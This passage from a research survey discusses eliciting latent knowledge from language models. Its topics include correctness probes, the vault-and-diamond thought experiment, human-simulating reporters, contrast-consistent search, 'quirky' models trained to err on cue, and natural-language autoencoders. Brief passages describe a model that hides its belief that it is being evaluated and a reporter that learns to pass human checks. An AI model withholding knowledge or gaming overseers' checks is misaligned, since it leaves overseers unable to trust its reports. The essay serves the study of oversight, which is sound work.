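No published study appears to have reported this measure for a correctness probe, though three come close. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) collects one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question. It separates errors where at least one of the six answers is right from errors where all six are wrong, and groups the second kind by how often the model repeats the wrong answer. But it puts all the questions with a right greedy answer into one group. Saynova and colleagues separated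 recall from shortcuts, but their shortcut group contains no right answers. Shi and colleagues compared right answers with one another, but they measured how far the hidden states moved, not a correctness probe's score.

The result is hard to predict. Gekhman and colleagues chose their training data so that the probe would not just learn which questions the model knows. In this test, learning which questions the model knows would help a probe spot guesses, but it would help less with predictable shortcuts.

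*LUMOS* already has most of the data for a first attempt. Its models gave many right answers both about facts in their training text and about events they had never read about, so a researcher could compare the probe's scores for the two groups. The researcher would first have to remove the dates from the questions, or the probe could separate the groups by detecting mentions of 2025.

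## Whether training on checkable answers can elicit latent knowledge

Swapping Lindgren for Jansson works as a test because anyone can look up where both were born. A model's knowledge would be especially useful on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. The obvious plan is to train a probe on questions people can check and hope it also works on the rest.

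### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. It contains a predictor, a model that predicts what the security camera would show if a given plan were carried out. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good.

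Some plans end with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a convincing fake. The video looks fine, but the predictor presumably could not have predicted it without inferring that the fake would be there. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on simple plans whose results people fully understand.

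Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They score equally well because they give the same answer whenever the person would be right. When the thief leaves a good fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is still there.

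Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they lead training to favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 scenes and miss ten thefts, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, stage some tampering and label the scenes, since the operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss. Training on these labels rules out a reporter that simulates the observer. But a reporter could still match them by simulating an ideally careful person who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. In the table, the operator staged the ten missed thefts, and the predictor understands every scene.

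| Reporter | Matches the observers' labels | Matches the operator's labels | Tampering that no person would understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 990 | 1,000 | Reports it |
| Simulates an ordinary observer | 1,000 | 990 | Misses it |
| Simulates an ideally careful person | 990 | 1,000 | Misses it |

AI assistants could teach people to label questions that they can't label now. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because training may give a network some knowledge far more efficiently than any process could explain it to people. They also consider penalizing reporters that are complex or slow, and for each penalty they find a possible case where it fails.

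The report rules out a method if it has a single plausible failure, so ruling one out doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator in a real model. Paul Christiano, the report's first author, put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Said but not known, known but not said

When a model has latent knowledge, it knows something that it doesn't say. Correctness labels then fail to show what the model knows, as they do when it gives a right answer by luck.

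| | Lucky right answer | Latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that fit the training labels equally well | The model recalls the birthplace, or infers it from the name | The reporter translates what the predictor knows, or simulates a person |
| A case that separates them | Tove Jansson, born in Helsinki | A theft that people cannot detect |
| Who can label that case | Anyone with a reference book | Possibly nobody |

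However, the ambiguity about a birthplace concerns how the model reached its answer, while the ambiguity in the vault concerns what the reporter learned to read. A correctness probe can have both problems. It may respond to whatever graders tend to mark as right, and even when the graders are correct, some of the answers are lucky guesses.

Training on correctness labels penalises a perfect detector of knowledge when it gives a low score to answers that are right by luck. Training on the observers' labels similarly penalises the direct translator when it reports a theft the observers missed.

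Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs that together make a strong case for it, and these come close to sensitivity. Some feature of the predictor's computation must reliably track the diamond, and that tracking must help explain why the predictor does well. In this case, the predictor's output must also fit the actual world, where the diamond is gone, much better than a world where the diamond is still there. A predictor that was right by accident would not qualify. Most experiments on latent knowledge use a looser standard and count a model as knowing an answer if a probe can find it.

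### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, the method that Levinstein and Herrmann later tested on negated statements. It takes a yes-or-no question and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It then subtracts the average hidden state of each kind, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's scores for the two copies, training minimises

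$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe with labels reached 83.7%. (The method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues took whichever gave the higher accuracy.)

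Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seems to have detected knowledge that UnifiedQA had stopped expressing, though the model may not have been copying the errors. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused it instead.

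Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the training target is not specific to truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions a film, let $h$ be 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. If $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$, the first term of the target is $[h-h]^2 = 0$, and the second is also 0 because one of the scores is 0. A probe that detects mentions of films therefore does as well on this target as a perfect probe for truth.

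The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, prompts about film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random. Contrast-consistent search then did no better than chance at judging whether a review was positive, and in many runs the probe identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

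In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as always wrong about companies but did not include her answer to the question. Nearly half of the probes gave wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. A probe that reports a character's view resembles the human simulator on a small scale. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because representing what many people believe helps a model predict internet text.

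Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that these labels record what people know, and that there is no well-defined way to label what the model knows.

### Models that err on cue

Researchers can test whether a probe reports knowledge that a model withholds only if they know what the model is withholding. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by training eight models on each of 12 tasks. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

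The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts with the easiest quarter of the questions, and tested them on Bob's prompts with the hardest quarter. This imitates the situation in ELK, where people can label easy cases in which they trust the model but need answers to hard cases in which they don't.

The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 for the truth. A probe trained on Bob's own answers had 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts had 0.87. The share of the gap that the best probe closed is

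$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53} \approx 0.76,$$

or 75% before rounding. So the models' hidden states still carried much of the right answer when the output was wrong, and a probe trained on easy questions could find it.

Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Either kind of probe fits the training labels, because Alice's answers are true and are also what the model outputs. Results also varied by task. The best probe closed 92% of the gap on review sentiment but only 40% on science questions.

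This result is encouraging, but it tests for a different bad reporter from the human simulator in the vault example. Bob's rule contradicts many of the labels used to train the probe, so a probe that followed it would fit those labels poorly. A human simulator would agree with all of them. Mallen and colleagues show that a probe can separate the truth from a model's output, which is easier than separating the truth from what the labelers would believe.

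The results also don't separate knowledge from luck. One task is to judge whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, which a model can often infer from the city's name. The probe closed 92% of the gap on this task, but an inferred answer would count as knowledge in that score.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a less ambitious approach that flags suspicious answers without correcting them. They combined probe scores from all layers, recorded the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. Using the best probes, the detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Some of that separation may come from the difference in names, since the detector still scored 0.75 to 0.90 on the three tasks where Bob's answers differed little from Alice's.

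### When a probe and an answer disagree

If a model hasn't been trained to give wrong answers, a gap between the probe and the output doesn't necessarily mean that the model is withholding anything. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the percentage of right answers from probes and outputs in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The tests were general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), two-option science questions (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK).

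| | GPT2-XL's answers | Probe | GPT-J's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes always did better than the models' outputs, which could suggest that the models knew more than their outputs showed. Liu and colleagues therefore looked at how confident the probe and the output each were. If a model clearly represented the right answer internally but failed to output it, the probe should be confidently right where the output is confidently wrong. They found a significant number of such cases only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, most disagreements occurred when the probe or the output was unsure, or because each did better on different questions.

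The probe also had the advantage of learning from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with their true answers, its answers became more accurate than the original probe's on SciQ and CREAK, though not on BoolQ. A badly placed cut-off between "true" and "false" in the output could also explain part of the gap on CREAK.

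A probe can still be useful even if it doesn't detect latent knowledge. Averaging GPT-J's output probabilities with the probe's, using a fitted weight, raised accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%. Mallen and colleagues likewise argue that a method for eliciting latent knowledge can help even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's output, as long as it makes different mistakes.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts the right option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. The table gives the accuracy of each model's own answers and how many percentage points more accurate the knowledge probe is.

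| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe adds | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 58.8% | 21.3 | 56.7% | 19.6 |
| Stereotypes about age (BBQ-Age) | 83.2% | 9.3 | 59.9% | 29.3 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 47.8% | 2.5 | 32.6% | 4.1 |
| Science and mathematics exams (MMLU) | 65.2% | 0.2 | 54.7% | 0.2 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | 0.2 |

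The knowledge probe adds almost nothing on ordinary science questions. The large gaps appear where something other than ignorance, such as a popular myth or a stereotype, can cause a model to answer wrongly. This fits the idea that a model can have knowledge it doesn't use.

Some of what the probe learns could also be about the test. About half of the stereotype questions don't contain enough information to settle the answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, and the knowledge probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on the right options can learn that "undetermined" is often correct and which wordings it goes with, even if the model never reached that answer.

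Park and colleagues then changed the hidden state so that the model would act on what the knowledge probe read. Let the columns of $W_{\text{know}}$ and $W_{\text{pred}}$ hold the weights that each probe uses for each option. Leaving out constant terms, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h + W_{\text{pred}}\big(W_{\text{pred}}^\top W_{\text{pred}}\big)^{-1}\big(W_{\text{know}}^\top h - W_{\text{pred}}^\top h\big)$$

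Multiplying by $W_{\text{pred}}^\top$ gives $W_{\text{pred}}^\top h' = W_{\text{know}}^\top h$, so the prediction probe now gives the scores the knowledge probe gave before the change. Applying a stronger version of this change in six layers raised Llama's accuracy on the misconceptions from 56.7% to 73.5%. When Qwen answered the same kind of question without options, a similar change raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

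For ELK, the transfer results matter more than those gains. Probes trained on one set of questions often helped little on another, though probes trained on the misconceptions test raised agreement between the model and the knowledge probe on the age stereotypes by 5.72 points. A probe for questions that nobody can check has to be trained on other questions, so poor transfer between checkable sets is a bad sign for this approach.

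### Training with a description of the checker

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the flawed labels but telling the model how flawed they are. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model is about to get. When the model is later used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting one, where $s$ was a number between 0.5 and 1.5 disclosed in the prompt. When a test prompt then gave $s$ as 0, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after the same training without $s$ disclosed. But training with $s$ disclosed failed in three of nine runs.

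This is an easier version of the problem. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so training directly rewarded honesty at one end of the scale, and the model only had to extend that behavior to the rest. In the vault case, nobody can reward an honest report of an undetected theft.

The other experiment is closer in that respect, because none of its training examples showed the desired behaviour. Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles with a description of each slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no descriptions. The model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the descriptions prevented less than half of the drop.

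### Reading hidden states as text

Other methods turn hidden states into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a persona inside the model to reveal latent knowledge, on the grounds that models explain their own computations better than other models do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model together, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to rebuild it from the description. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

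This training uses no truth labels, so it doesn't reward a description for matching what a person would conclude. It doesn't directly reward accuracy either, because a misleading description would be rewarded just as much if the second copy could still rebuild the hidden state from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

The need for tools that elicit latent knowledge is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of what a model works out may therefore never appear in its text.

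### What perturbation tests add, and where they stop

The safety test does little to expose a human simulator. Rewording the question about the diamond doesn't change what a person would conclude from the video, so the simulator's answer stays the same, just as a model that bases its answer on the name still outputs "Sweden".

A sensitivity test can expose a human simulator. An operator stages two scenes that look identical on video, one with the real diamond on the pedestal and one with a fake. The direct translator's answer changes between the scenes, while the human simulator's stays the same. The test works only if the predictor has some information about the swap, such as the plan that led to it. Otherwise its hidden states are identical in both scenes, and even a perfect translator couldn't tell them apart.

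Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar check that doesn't require knowing the truth in every case. People compare the reporter's answers across many scenes and look for suspicious patterns. Suppose two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, but it is obvious in only one of the videos. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that video is probably simulating a person.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" raises the objection that a reporter could learn which checks people can apply and give answers that pass them. The paper doesn't treat this objection as conclusive, because keeping false answers consistent across many randomly chosen scenes might take more computation than answering honestly. However, a weak check achieves little, as contrast-consistent search shows.

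Stronger checks need cases where the tester knows the truth but the labellers don't. Small models trained on text about invented people could supply them. Suppose the text gives everyone's actual birth city, surnames usually suggest the right one, and the labellers see only the surnames. A researcher trains an after-answer probe on people whose surnames suggest the right city, so all the labels are correct, then tests it on the exceptions, limited to people whose actual city the model has demonstrably stored. If the probe scores the stored city higher, it has learned something like direct translation, but if it scores the city suggested by the surname higher, it has learned to predict the labellers.

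This test repeats the matched-name swap, except that the labellers, not the model, rely on the shortcut. It would test for a human simulator more directly than Bob's errors do, because the labellers' rule fits every training label. But the researcher can run it only because someone wrote down where the invented people were born. A probe that passed could still fail on tampering that no person understands, and no tester could build that case in advance.
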